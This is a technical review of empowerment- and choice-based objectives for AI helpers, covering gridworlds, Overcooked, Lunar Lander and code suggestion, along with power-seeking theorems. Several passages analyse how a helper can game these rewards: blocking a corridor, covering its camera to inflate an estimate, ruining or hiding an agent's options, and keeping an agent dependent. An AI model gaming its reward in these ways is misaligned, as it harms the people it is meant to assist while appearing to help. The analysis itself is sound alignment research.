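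Entropic choice equals empowerment in the 2005 sense only if the agent's policy also happens to make every reachable end state equally likely, as the maximum in the definition does. The agent in the corridor comes close, with 1.56 bits of entropic choice and 1.58 bits of empowerment.

When outcomes are noisy, entropic choice can exceed empowerment, as it does for the agent on ice. A helper could therefore raise entropic choice by pushing the other agent onto ice.

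Entropic choice measures the other agent's options under its actual policy, which has the advantage that the helper gains almost nothing by opening a door the other agent hardly ever uses. But measuring choice this way also gives the helper some reason to keep the other agent undecided.

### What "most goals" means

Being able to reach more states is useful to an agent only if it helps with the agent's goal. To connect the two, Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on the theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) that most reward functions favour keeping options open. A reward function here represents a goal by giving each state a number for how good it is.

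"Most" comes from counting the possible goals. Suppose an agent stands at a fork where the western path leads to cell A and the eastern path leads to a junction that leads on to B or C. All three cells are equally far away. Each goal gives one cell 3 points, another 2 and the last one 1, so there are six possible goals. A is the best cell for two of them and B or C is the best for the other four, so going east is optimal for two thirds of the goals.

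The general theorem compares what the paper calls the power of two states, which is roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average over a range of reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Take any way of dividing belief among finitely many reward functions.
2. Produce all the variants that result from swapping rewards between states.
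3. Count the variants in which state s has more power than state s′, and those in which it has less.

If the futures available from s contain a copy of those available from s′, the count for s is at least as large as the count for s′ at every discount factor below 1.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that the majority can be large and grows with the number of symmetries. In a small example, its theorem guarantees that at least three quarters of the variants favour staying alive, while the earlier theorem guaranteed at least half. According to the paper, perhaps only one in a million reward functions of this kind would make it optimal for Pac-Man, the arcade game character, to die immediately.

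The count is a poor guide to helping a particular agent, though. An agent at the fork that wants A has one of the two goals for which going east is wrong, and a helper that closed the western path to give it B and C would harm it. The helper would have a two-thirds chance of being right only if all six goals were equally likely, and the theorem does not establish that they are. Swapping rewards between states produces many goals that nobody has, and each counts as much as a common one. If most people at the fork want A because the exit is there, closing the western path is wrong for most of them, even though it is right for most reward functions.

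The theorem also requires the eastern futures to contain a copy of the western one, which a larger number of states does not guarantee. If B and C were ten steps further away than A, there would be no such copy, and an agent that discounts later rewards heavily might prefer A for most goals. A helper rewarded for discrete choice counts only the states within its horizon and does not check for a copy.

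Another gap is that a helped agent may be far from optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which presents the same theory, uses optimal policies to model highly intelligent agents and extends the theory to learned policies in a separate chapter. A helped agent may never find the better cell among those the helper has opened up, or it may get lost among them.

This matters mainly when the helper adds some options by removing others. When help only adds options, as when opening a door leaves every existing path unchanged, an agent that chooses well can ignore the new room, so no goal becomes harder to reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues built a gridworld for each situation.

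### The door and the dead end

In the Door gridworld, the helped agent's goal is behind a door that stays open only while the helper operates its switch. In the Dead End gridworld, the helper can block the corridor that leads to the goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues varied the horizon (1, 3 or 12 steps) and the helper's discount factor (0.1 or 0.7). They checked whether the helper opened the door and kept the corridor clear.

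The helper can learn to open the door without any information about the goal, since the open door lets the helped agent reach the cells behind it. With a horizon of one step, an open door increases discrete choice only when the helped agent is right beside it, while a horizon of 12 steps can register the increase when the agent is still far away. The helper has to walk to the switch first, so the gain is discounted. If the walk takes four steps, the gain is multiplied by 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 with a discount factor of 0.7, and by 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 with a discount factor of 0.1.

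In Dead End, a high discount factor can do harm. Combined with a short horizon, it led the helper to block the corridor and keep the helped agent from its goal.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the helper uses discrete choice with a horizon of one step, and the helped agent stands in a room at the mouth of the corridor. It can stay put or step in any of four directions, one of which leads into the corridor, so it has 5 possible end states. Inside the corridor, it can only go forward, go back or stay, which makes 3. If the helper steps into the corridor's entrance, the agent remains in the room with 4. The helper compares the discounted totals:

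| Helper's action | Helped agent's choice at each step | Total, discount factor 0.1 | Total, discount factor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the corridor clear | 5, then 3 from the next step on | 5.33 | 12.00 |
| Blocks the entrance | 4 | 4.44 | 13.33 |

With a discount factor of 0.1, the helper gives almost no weight to later steps, so it leaves the entrance open because blocking it would immediately remove one of the agent's options. With 0.7, it gives more weight to the many later steps the agent would spend in a narrow space, so it blocks the entrance. In this example, the helper rates blocking as the better choice at any discount factor above 0.5, without considering the goal at the end of the corridor.

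A longer horizon changes the result. Suppose the room has nine cells and the corridor four. The helped agent can get from any of these 13 cells to any other within 12 steps, so entering the corridor doesn't reduce its discrete choice. Blocking the entrance would reduce its options from 13 cells to 9 at every step, which is worse at either discount factor. Entropic choice gives weaker protection against blocking. An agent that walks to its goal and usually stays there has low entropy even over 12 steps, because it rarely walks back even though it can.

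Patience is therefore safe only when the helper also counts options far enough ahead. Making a harmless helper more patient without lengthening its horizon can make it obstructive. The right horizon depends on the board, since twelve steps are enough to reach past a corridor of four cells but not one of forty.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE, Du and colleagues' simulation-based method, on the same two gridworlds with a range of horizons. It opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 steps and avoided blocking the corridor only at horizons of 1 and 2, so it did both only at a horizon of 2. This may be partly because AvE's random trajectories seldom reach distant cells, such as those beyond a door.

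The sweep suggests that AvE needs tuning. However, the proposers of a rival method ran the sweep on boards they had designed, and their own helper also needed suitable settings. To choose a horizon for either method, a programmer has to know what good help looks like on that board, which is easy with a door and a corridor but harder when nobody knows in advance what the other agent needs.

### Sharing resources and gathering food

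Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether rewarding choice leads a helper to share resources, in addition to opening up space as with doors and corridors. The failure rate was 0.336 with a helper that acted at random, 0.081 with one trained with supervision for the task itself, and about 0.07 to 0.08 with helpers trained on choice. Both kinds of training therefore removed more than three quarters of the failures that occurred with the random helper. They differed by about 0.01 at most, so the result supports calling them equal but not ranking one above the other.

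The transition table is impractical for larger games. Two agents on 25 cells with one door have about 1,250 joint states, and the helper has to see the helped agent in each of them several times to estimate the probabilities. Extra objects multiply the number of states, and in a continuous world the helper may never see the same state twice. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore used immediate choice for larger games.

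One of these games was level-based foraging, a standard test of cooperation in which agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and food item has a level. Agents standing next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level, so an agent that finds food above its own level has to wait for a partner. The helper here has to go where the other agent needs it, rather than remove an obstacle.

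The link between more choice and more food is less obvious here. One plausible reason for it is that an agent waiting beside an item repeats the same action, so the entropy of its next action is low. Once the helper arrives and the two collect the item, the agent can move on and its actions become more varied. If so, the reward works because the helped agent acts predictably when stuck. An agent that tried random actions when stuck would give the opposite signal, like the agent enclosed by blocks.

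### Protection from pursuers

In Tag, pursuers chase the helped agent across a continuous plane, and the helpers can protect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues slowed the helped agent to 70% of its speed, which makes escaping without help harder, and made the helpers invisible to it.

Immediate choice can serve as a rough measure of safety in this game. When a pursuer is close behind, an agent has few good directions to run, so a policy that favours better actions puts most of its probability on those few. When no pursuer is nearby, many directions are about equally good, and the policy spreads its probability over them. A helper can therefore raise immediate choice by keeping the pursuers away.

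Because the helped agent cannot see the helpers, they can affect its action probabilities only by changing something it does perceive, such as its own position or the pursuers' positions. If it could see them, they might collect the reward without helping, by standing where their presence made its actions more random. Making the helpers invisible gives a cleaner test, but one less like ordinary assistance, in which people see their helpers and respond to them.

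Across their environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that helpers trained on choice performed about as well as helpers explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases better. Choice may sometimes work better than the real objective because it gives the helper feedback more often, and a frequent, roughly correct signal can be easier to learn from than a rare, exact one. In Tag, for example, a penalty for capture arrives only when a pursuer catches the helped agent, while immediate choice changes from step to step as the pursuers approach or fall back.

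In foraging and Tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the reward directly from the helped agent's policy. The policy was a program they had trained, so they could read the exact probability of each action in every state. These results therefore do not show that a helper can learn all this by watching. A helper assisting a person would have to estimate the probabilities from the person's past actions, often in situations it had seen once or never, and errors in the estimate would become errors in the reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method with a table learned from observation only in the small gridworlds.

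### An attempt to reuse the choice reward

An anonymous report, *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), tested the choice reward in another gridworld. A wall with two doors separates the helped agent from its goal, and there is only one key. The helper never sees the goal, which can be in the top or bottom row beyond the wall but was usually in the top row during training.

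After a million training steps with the choice reward, the helper had still not learned to assist. Episodes lasted close to the 1,000-step limit, which means the helped agent hardly ever reached its goal. Helpers that received the helped agent's own reward, based on its distance from the goal, did learn to assist in the same world.

This is weak evidence against the method. The report calls the result surprising and suggests that its implementation may be at fault. It does not specify which measure of choice was used or how it was estimated. The helped agent also differed from the one that Franzmeyer and colleagues assumed. It searched for a sequence of moves towards its goal, took the first move of the best one it found, and then searched again. Such an agent may vary its actions little, which would leave a reward based on variety with little to measure.

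A helper trained on the actual goals can learn to serve only the common ones, a problem that a choice reward should avoid. One such helper in the report succeeded in 60% of test episodes when the goal was usually in the top row, and in none when it was usually in the bottom row. When the programmers replayed the rarer starting positions more often during training, the success rates changed to 40% and 70%, respectively. Each rate comes from ten episodes, so only the complete failure on the rare goals is clearly distinguishable from chance.

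## Helpers that learn how much the other agent's actions matter

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., NeurIPS 2024) uses neural networks in place of a simulator or a table of the other agent's moves, which only works in a world small enough for the helper to see each state many times. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), learns from experience how much the helped agent's actions change what happens later, and rewards the helper for increasing that effect.

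### One action and a random future state

ESR measures effective empowerment one action at a time. It pairs each action of the helped agent with a later state from the same episode, chosen by moving forward and stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The discount factor therefore replaces the horizon in setting how far ahead that state is. The average is about ten steps with γ = 0.9 and about a hundred with γ = 0.99.

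If s is the current state, a the helped agent's action and s⁺ the future state, the information is

I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log₂ [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

The fraction divides the probability of the future state given the action by its probability before the action is known. For example, an agent at a fork might step east or west with equal probability. After a step east, it is later in the eastern room 90% of the time and in the western room 10% of the time, and these odds are reversed after a step west. When a step east leads to the eastern room, the fraction is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which gives 0.85 bits. When it leads to the western room, the fraction is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which gives −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits. If a block closed the way east, so that both steps led to the western room, the average would be 0.

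The helper's objective adds up this information over time, with later steps counting for less:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Because each term covers a single action, only actions with lasting effects contribute much. A step through a one-way door predicts where the agent will be ten steps later much better than a step in an open room, where the next step can undo it.

### The average outcome, or the furthest one

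Myers and colleagues explain the measure geometrically. Each action leads to a probability distribution over future states, and these distributions are the corners of a region. The paper equates the mutual information with the distance from the average distribution to the furthest corner and describes the helper as enlarging the region.

This holds only for the policy that maximises the information. For any other policy, mutual information is the average distance to the corners, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Suppose an agent goes left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time, and each action always has the same result. Its mutual information is 0.08 bits, but the distance to its furthest corner is log₂(1 / 0.01) = 6.64 bits, because it rarely goes right. Both figures are 1 bit when the agent goes each way half of the time.

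The ESR algorithm uses the average, so the slip does not affect the experiments. But the picture of a growing region fits potential empowerment, the maximised quantity from 2005, better than it fits ESR.

### From recorded play to a reward

The helper does not know the probabilities in the formula, so ESR estimates their ratio. Neural networks turn situations into lists of 100 numbers, which researchers call representations. There are three:

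- φ(s, b, a) represents the current state together with the helper's action b and the helped agent's action a.
- φ′(s, b) represents the same state and helper's action, without the helped agent's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a future state.

The program scores how well a situation fits a future by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. This sum is the inner product, written φᵀψ.

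The networks learn contrastively, by matching situations from recorded play to futures that followed them. The program draws a batch of situations, each paired with one such future, and scores every situation against every future in the batch. Suppose a batch has four futures, and one situation scores 2 with its true future and 0 with each of the others. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the true future gets e² / (e² + 3) ≈ 0.71. Training moves this probability closer to 1. The program also trains the networks to match each future to its situation, and it trains φ and φ′ separately against the same ψ.

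After enough training, each score approaches the logarithm of how much more likely the future is in that situation than in the recorded play as a whole, up to a constant. At the fork, suppose the eastern room makes up 30% of all recorded states. The score with the helped agent's step east approaches log(0.9 / 0.3), and the score without it approaches log(0.5 / 0.3). Subtracting one from the other removes the 30% and leaves log(0.9 / 0.5), the quantity in the definition. The helper's reward is this difference:

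r = (φ(s, b, a) − φ′(s, b))ᵀ ψ(s⁺)

Training then repeats three steps:

1. The helper and the helped agent play an episode, and the program stores it.
2. The program updates the three representations with the contrastive loss.
3. It calculates rewards with the new representations and uses reinforcement learning to improve the helper's policy.

This loop never uses the helped agent's goal. The constant left over from the scores shifts every reward by the same amount. Myers and colleagues note that this shift does not change the best policy, which is true when all episodes have the same length. If an episode ended as soon as the helped agent reached its goal, a positive constant would reward the helper for delay.

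The reward is also noisy, because it depends on which future state the program happens to draw. Myers and colleagues derived a version that averages over the futures, assuming that the values of ψ follow a bell curve, but it worked less well in practice.

### The theorem about average reward

To show that effective empowerment is worth maximising, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a theorem that links it to the helped agent's own reward. Let J be the reward that agent earns on average over the goals it might have, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let β measure how reliably the agent picks good actions, with 0 meaning that it acts at random. For a discount factor close enough to 1,

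√E ≤ (β / e) · J

Here e ≈ 2.718, and E is measured in nats (1 nat ≈ 1.44 bits). Rearranging the formula gives J ≥ (e / β) √E. When the helper raises effective empowerment, it raises this lower bound on the average reward, but the reward itself may not rise, and the agent may do worse on any particular goal.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that goals are spread evenly over states, so no state is more likely than another to be valuable, and that every state remains reachable. The second assumption holds in a world that regularly restarts from a random state. Without such restarts, it fails if the agent can die or a door can lock for good.

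The first assumption depends on how the programmer divides the world into states. Splitting one room into a hundred states gives that room a larger share of the possible goals. Ji and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 theorem by making the rewards of smaller states more variable, so splitting a state doesn't change the result. However, their theorem is about how well an agent adapts by itself and doesn't cover helpers.

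A further condition is that the helped agent knows how the helper will respond, because it is modeled as valuing each action by what will follow given the helper's policy. A weak agent may not know this.

The formula has a stark consequence for an agent that acts almost at random. Since J cannot exceed 1, E cannot exceed (β / e)²:

| β | Chance of picking the better of two actions worth 1 and 0 | Upper limit on effective empowerment (bits) |
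|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.195 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.76 |

The limit comes from the long look-ahead. With a discount factor near 1, the future state is so far away that a single step no longer affects it directly. The action is informative only because it reveals the agent's goal, which determines where the agent will spend its time. Random actions reveal no goal, so a helper could do a great deal for an agent that acts randomly and see almost no change in its own reward.

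Over a short look-ahead, the same agent can have high effective empowerment. If it picks among five actions at random in the open, it has 2.32 bits over one step, so a helper would still earn reward by clearing blocks around it. But the theorem does not cover short look-aheads and does not connect this reward to the agent's goals.

The limit for near-random agents is better supported than the theorem. The proof first shows that an agent's actions carry at most (β / e)² nats of information about its goal. It then tightens this limit by multiplying it by the square of the average reward, on the grounds that rewards are at most 1, but that fact justifies only a looser limit. Consider two equally likely goals, each making one of two actions worth 1 and the other worth 0. With β = 1, the agent's action carries 0.16 bits about its goal. The first limit is 0.195 bits, but the second is only 0.10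 bits, which is below the actual value. The theorem may still be true for discount factors near 1, but the proof does not establish it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts the theorem to agents built on language models and refers back to the same proof.

### More blocks on the board

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on the block gridworld from Du and colleagues, with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. On a 5×5 board, 10 blocks and the helped agent leave only 14 free cells. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

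With two blocks, ESR ended with about the same reward as AvE, the simulation-based method that had freed the agent in every trial in 2020, but AvE learned faster. With five or more blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than a helper that moved blocks at random. Two helpers that estimated what the other agent wanted also failed on every board except the easiest.

A helper that had learned nothing should do about as well as a random one. AvE's helper did worse, which suggests that its reward led it to make harmful moves. The experiment does not show why. As with the comparison by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the developers of a competing method ran the test.

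Two further tests changed parts of ESR. In the first, the helper took whichever action raised effective empowerment most at that moment and ignored later rewards. It did far worse than the standard helper, which used a discount factor of 0.9, so planning ahead matters for ESR even on these small boards. In the second, the networks did not receive the helper's own action. Performance fell most on the crowded boards, probably because the networks had to predict the future without knowing which block was about to move.

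### Cooking with a simulated partner

In Overcooked, two players share a kitchen, where they carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. According to *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), which uses the same game, each player can move in four directions, interact with an object or stay still, and each soup served earns the team 20 points. The helper has no actions that its partner lacks, so the capability gap is much smaller than in the block gridworld.

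The helped agent was a program trained to imitate recorded players. Myers and colleagues report these scores:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens. Each soup is worth 20 points, so its lead over the random helper in Cramped Room is about one extra soup per game. In Coordination Ring, where players must carry food around a ring-shaped kitchen, even the ESR team served less than one soup every two games.

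In Cramped Room, the pair scored 69.26 points with a random helper, so the partner could cook fairly well with little useful help. With an AvE helper, the pair scored 5.13 points, about one soup in four games, so the helper was probably getting in the way. Reward inference, a form of goal inference, also scored below the random helper.

One recorded episode from Coordination Ring shows how the ESR reward can differ from a reward for making soup. The helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Filling the nearly full pot might have produced a soup sooner, but following the partner gave the partner's choice of pot more effect on what happened next.

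The theorem requires goals to be spread evenly over states, but the Overcooked partner always wants to serve soup. The scores therefore do not test the theorem, though they are evidence that the reward works in these kitchens.

### Raising the estimate without helping

ESR assumes that both agents observe the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that a helper able to restrict its own observations might game the reward, though they do not test this. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the hall, and always turns left in the kitchen and right in the hall. A helper that can see which room the person is in can predict the turn, so the turn carries no information. If the helper covers its camera until the person moves, it can infer from the turn which room the person was in and therefore where the person will be next. The empowerment estimate rises from 0 to 1 bit, but the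 person has gained nothing. A more capable helper is likely to have more ways to control what it sees.

Another weakness is that information does not depend on whether the outcome is the one the agent wanted. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example with two equally likely goals and controls that deliver the intended one 90% of the time. If someone swaps the controls so that pursuing either goal leads to the other, the agent never gets what it wants, but an observer can still learn 0.9 bits about its goal from the outcome. ESR's reward has the same weakness if the helped agent keeps acting as before. The ESR theorem assumes an agent that notices the swap and can therefore use the other control without losing anything.

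Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also argue that methods like ESR can favour useless influence. In their example, an agent has four possible goals and three steps to act. The helper can either let the agent reach any of the goals, or block them all and give it seven switches that affect nothing it cares about. Potential empowerment is 3.70 bits with the goals and 9 bits with the switches, so a helper that maximised potential empowerment would choose the switches.

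However, ESR uses effective empowerment, and an agent that reliably pursues its goal never touches the switches, so its effective empowerment with them is zero. With the goals open, its actions do affect the outcome, provided its goal varies between episodes, so ESR would choose correctly for this agent. For an agent that presses buttons at random, the switches can again score higher, so effective empowerment offers the least protection to the least capable agents.

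### Later tests with people and language models

ESR requires access to the helped agent's actions, which may be hard to get outside a simulation because a camera records movements but not commands. The helper also learns by trial and error alongside the agent it helps, which would be slow and possibly unpleasant for a person. In the 2024 experiments, all the helped agents were programs.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies a related objective to helping people. The helper is a language model that suggests code to a person writing a program. Its objective is effective empowerment with a discount factor of 0, so it covers only the immediate effect of the next piece of text. The person has little influence when writing text that is easy to predict, so the helper should write those parts and stop where the person has a real choice to make.

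The helper trains on existing programs, without trial and error with a partner. Starting at a random point in a program, a language model estimates how likely the following text is, and the helper learns to suggest the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. The threshold was about 80% in the simulated tests. In the study with people it was about 6%, roughly the total probability of twelve pieces of text that are each 80% likely, so the helper's suggestions went well beyond nearly certain text.

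Eighteen people used this helper and an untrained version of the same model, limited to 20 pieces of text per suggestion. Fourteen preferred the trained helper. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Since the untrained helper had received no training on programs of this kind, these differences could have come from the stopping rule, the training in general, or both.

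The simulated tests did compare stopping rules, and the threshold nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate, on average, relative to training without it. But the helpers were weaker than the simulated programmers by parameter count. The helpers had 8 or 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the programmers were language models with 27 or 70 billion.

Under the same rule, a much stronger helper could leave the person fewer decisions, because the better a model predicts a person's code, the longer the stretches that pass the threshold. In the tests by Ellis and colleagues, the untrained helper model made the predictions without seeing the programming problem, which limited how much it could predict. If a model could predict the whole solution, the rule would favor writing all of it.

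## What the objectives reward when the helper is far more capable

The rule for suggesting code is one case in which a stronger helper changes what an objective rewards. More cases follow from the definitions if the helper grows stronger while the agent it helps stays the same. These cases are calculations on small invented boards, not experimental findings, except where a named study reports a result.

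### A limit set by the helped agent's own actions

An agent's actions cannot carry more information about the future than the actions themselves contain. An agent with |A| actions that takes n of them in a row has |A|ⁿ possible sequences, and the entropy of its choice among them is at most n log₂ |A|. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so

Eₙ(s) ≤ n log₂ |A|

This formula doesn't include the helper, so an agent with five actions has at most 2.32 bits of empowerment over one step and 6.97 bits over three, however capable its helper is. A small board can reduce this maximum, because the entropy of the end state is at most the logarithm of the number of states. On a board with 25 cells, an agent's position carries at most 4.64 bits.

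In the block scene with a horizon of one step, even a weak helper can maximize the agent's empowerment by clearing all four sides, and a stronger helper can only do so sooner. If the agent waits in place and the discount factor is 0.9, a helper that clears one block per step earns a total of 18.9 bits, while one that clears all four in the first step earns 20.9. Once all four sides are clear, the helper can gain only by preventing later losses.

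The other measures have similar limits, except for the variance that Du and colleagues used in place of empowerment in Lunar Lander. ESR adds up the information in single actions, so with five actions and a discount factor of 0.9 its total is at most 23.2 bits. Immediate choice cannot exceed 2.32 bits for the same agent. The variance, however, grows with distance. If two equally likely outcomes move from ten cells apart to a hundred, the variance rises from 25 to 2,500 while the empowerment stays at 1 bit. The further a helper can move the other agent, the more it can therefore gain.

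An empowerment objective can give a robot a reason to leave the person in charge, even when the robot could do everything itself. Du and colleagues describe a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects or carry the person. Carrying earns no reward under empowerment if the person's actions make no difference to where they end up.

However, a helper can approach the limit without giving the agent anywhere new to go. On an open board, an agent with five actions has 125 possible sequences of three moves, but these end in only 25 cells because the order of the moves doesn't affect where the agent ends up. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the state includes both the helper and the agent. Suppose the helper copies the agent's first move and then stands still. Its final position records that first move. Each of the five first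 moves leaves 13 possible end cells for the agent, which makes 65 end states and raises the agent's empowerment from 4.64 to 6.02 bits. If the helper can see which way a trapped agent pushes, it can also respond to each push with a different step. The agent's empowerment then rises from 0 towards 2.32 bits with every block still in place.

A longer horizon raises the limit, but the number of action sequences to simulate grows exponentially, and on a small board the agent soon has no new cells to reach. Doubling the agent's actions from five to ten also raises the limit, by 1 bit per step, and a strong helper can keep supplying new tools and controls. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that a robot maximising empowerment as defined in 2005 would offer people as many actions as possible. The formula does not measure whether a person can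 still find the right action among a thousand.

### Overrating the helped agent

On an open board, an agent that can stay or step in any of four directions can end in any of 25 cells after three steps, an empowerment of 4.64 bits. A weaker agent that can only stay or step right can end in any of 4 cells, or 2 bits. If the helper assumes the weaker agent can also move in all four directions, it counts 21 cells that agent cannot reach.

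Overrating the agent's options does harm when it changes which action looks best. Suppose the weaker agent stands between two blocks, with walls above and below. The right-hand block closes off a dead-end passage of three cells, and the left-hand block closes off an open field. The helper has time to remove one block. If it assumes the agent can move freely, it counts 4 end cells (2 bits) for removing the right-hand block and 10 (3.32 bits) for removing the left-hand one. It therefore removes the left-hand block, but the agent can't move left and is still trapped. Removing the right-hand block would have given the agent the full 2 bits.

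A more capable helper could fix this mistake or make it worse. If it can remove both blocks, it frees the agent even though its model is wrong, because the opening the agent can't use does no harm. But if it can rebuild the surroundings, it may replace options the agent uses with ones the agent can't. For example, a ramp to one upper floor gives a wheelchair user access to two floors, or 1 bit. If the helper replaces the ramp with ladders to three upper floors, it calculates four reachable floors, or 2 bits, but the wheelchair user has lost the only usable way up.

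Du and colleagues give the example of a helper that leaves one door shut because the person cannot fit through it. That helper would need a better model of the person than their gridworld helper had.

A helper can also underrate the other agent. Yang and colleagues estimate how much an agent's first action reveals about its position three steps later, assuming it moves at random after that action. For an agent with five actions on an open board, this gives 0.71 bits, compared with 4.64 bits if the agent can plan all three moves. The helped agent in their experiments was a path planner, so the estimate underestimated its ability to follow routes that take several deliberate steps.

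The natural remedy is a better model of the helped agent. Choice and ESR build one by recording what the agent does, but this requires many observations and bases the help on the agent's current habits. If the way to an agent's left has always been blocked, the record cannot show that the agent would learn to use it once it was open. The helper then has no reason to open that side, and the agent gets no chance to learn.

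### An experiment with weaker and stronger pilots

Few experiments vary the helped agent's ability. Yang and colleagues varied the helper's abilities and kept the helped agent the same. Franzmeyer and colleagues slowed the fleeing agent in Tag, but did so in every condition.

The most direct evidence comes from the simulated Lunar Lander pilots that Du and colleagues used before their study with people. They started with a pilot that landed successfully in 58.2% of attempts on its own and made four versions of it, each with a different fault. They trained helpers for each version with and without the empowerment bonus.

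| Pilot's fault | Lands alone | With helper, no bonus | With helper and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no commands | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Repeats its previous command 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |

The bonus's effect depended more on the kind of fault a pilot had than on its severity. The last two pilots performed about equally well alone, yet the bonus raised one pilot's rate by 22 percentage points and lowered the other's by one. Du and colleagues report no measure of spread for these rates, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

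The pilot that gives no commands cannot influence the lander, so its effective empowerment is zero with any helper. The bonus still raised its success rate from 5.9% to 9.7%. If that gain is real, it cannot have come from giving the pilot more influence. It more likely came from making the lander steadier, since the bonus does not depend on who is flying.

This experiment varied the pilot's skill, but the helper had the same six thruster commands throughout. It did not test what happens when the helper also gains powers that the other agent lacks.

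### A reward for indecision

Measuring the agent's actual policy avoids overrating the agent, but it gives a low score to an agent that has several options and consistently prefers one. An agent that takes either of two actions with equal probability has 1 bit of immediate choice. If it takes one of them 95% of the time, it has 0.29 bits, and if it always takes the same one, it has 0 bits, even if it could freely take the other. Entropic choice and effective empowerment over that step have the same values when each action leads to a different place. Discrete choice gives the first two cases the same score, but it also gives the third the lowest possible score.

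Under the behaviour model that Franzmeyer and colleagues assume, the agent's probabilities depend on how much better one option is than the other. Take an agent that chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 with probability 0.95. A helper that can change the options, or what the agent knows about them, has several ways to affect its own reward:

| What the helper does | Value of the two options | Helper's reward (bits) | Value the agent gets on average |
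|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 and 0 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Doubles the better option | 2 and 0 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| Raises the worse option to match | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the better option worthless | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hides which option is which | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The helper loses most of its reward if it doubles what the agent wants, and it earns the same 1 bit whether it improves the worse option or ruins the better one. A weak helper may be unable to do any of these things, but a strong one can earn that bit in whichever way is easiest. Ruining or hiding something is often easier than creating something good.

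Franzmeyer and colleagues found evidence that choice and success often go together. In the foraging game, the helped agent's immediate choice averaged 55.3% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19.1% with a random one. Its reward, scaled so that 100% is the maximum, was 94.3% with the cooperative partner and 4.0% with the random one. In Tag, immediate choice was 56.7% of its maximum when the agent did well and 26.9% when it did badly. Helpers trained to increase the other agent's choice also did well. But those helpers had little power to spoil or disguise the other agent's options, and in Tag the other agent could not see the helpers. The correlation may not hold for a helper with more ways of raising choice.

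The theory behind ESR offers a better defence, because it assumes that the agent's goal varies and uses a long look-ahead. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want to end up in the eastern or the western room, and the helper does not know which. The agent's first step is towards its goal 95% of the time, and it gets there eventually even if that step is wrong. The first step then gives 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits of information about where the agent will end up. If the agent instead chose its first step by tossing a coin, that step would give no information, so the objective now favours the agent that usually steps towards its goal.

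This defence fails if the goal never changes. If the agent always wants the eastern room, the helper gets no reward over a long look-ahead, because the destination was never in doubt. The defence also weakens as the agent reveals its goal, because the version of effective empowerment in the proof treats the agent's past actions as part of the state. After the first step, only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the goal remain on average, so the helper can gain little more reward by helping.

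Another remedy is to use the maximum information in place of the actual information. This maximum, which is empowerment in the 2005 sense, is 1 bit in every row of the table, so the helper gains nothing by creating doubt. But the helper also gains nothing by improving either option, and the objective again counts options that the agent never uses.

Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that a constraint might solve corridor blocking. For example, the helper might have to keep the other agent's choice above a minimum but earn nothing extra for exceeding it. This would reduce the reward for indecision, but somebody would have to set the minimum, and an agent that always acts the same way would fall below any positive minimum.

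### Options that last only while the helper stays

In the block gridworld, the agent no longer needs help once its way is clear, because under the world's rules a block stays where the helper puts it. The reward does not produce this independence.

In Franzmeyer and colleagues' gridworld, the door stays open only while the helper stands on its switch. Their calculation of the weaker agent's choice assumes that the helper will stay there, so the helper would earn the same reward for a door wedged open as for one it holds open. If wedging the door takes time, the helper earns more by holding it.

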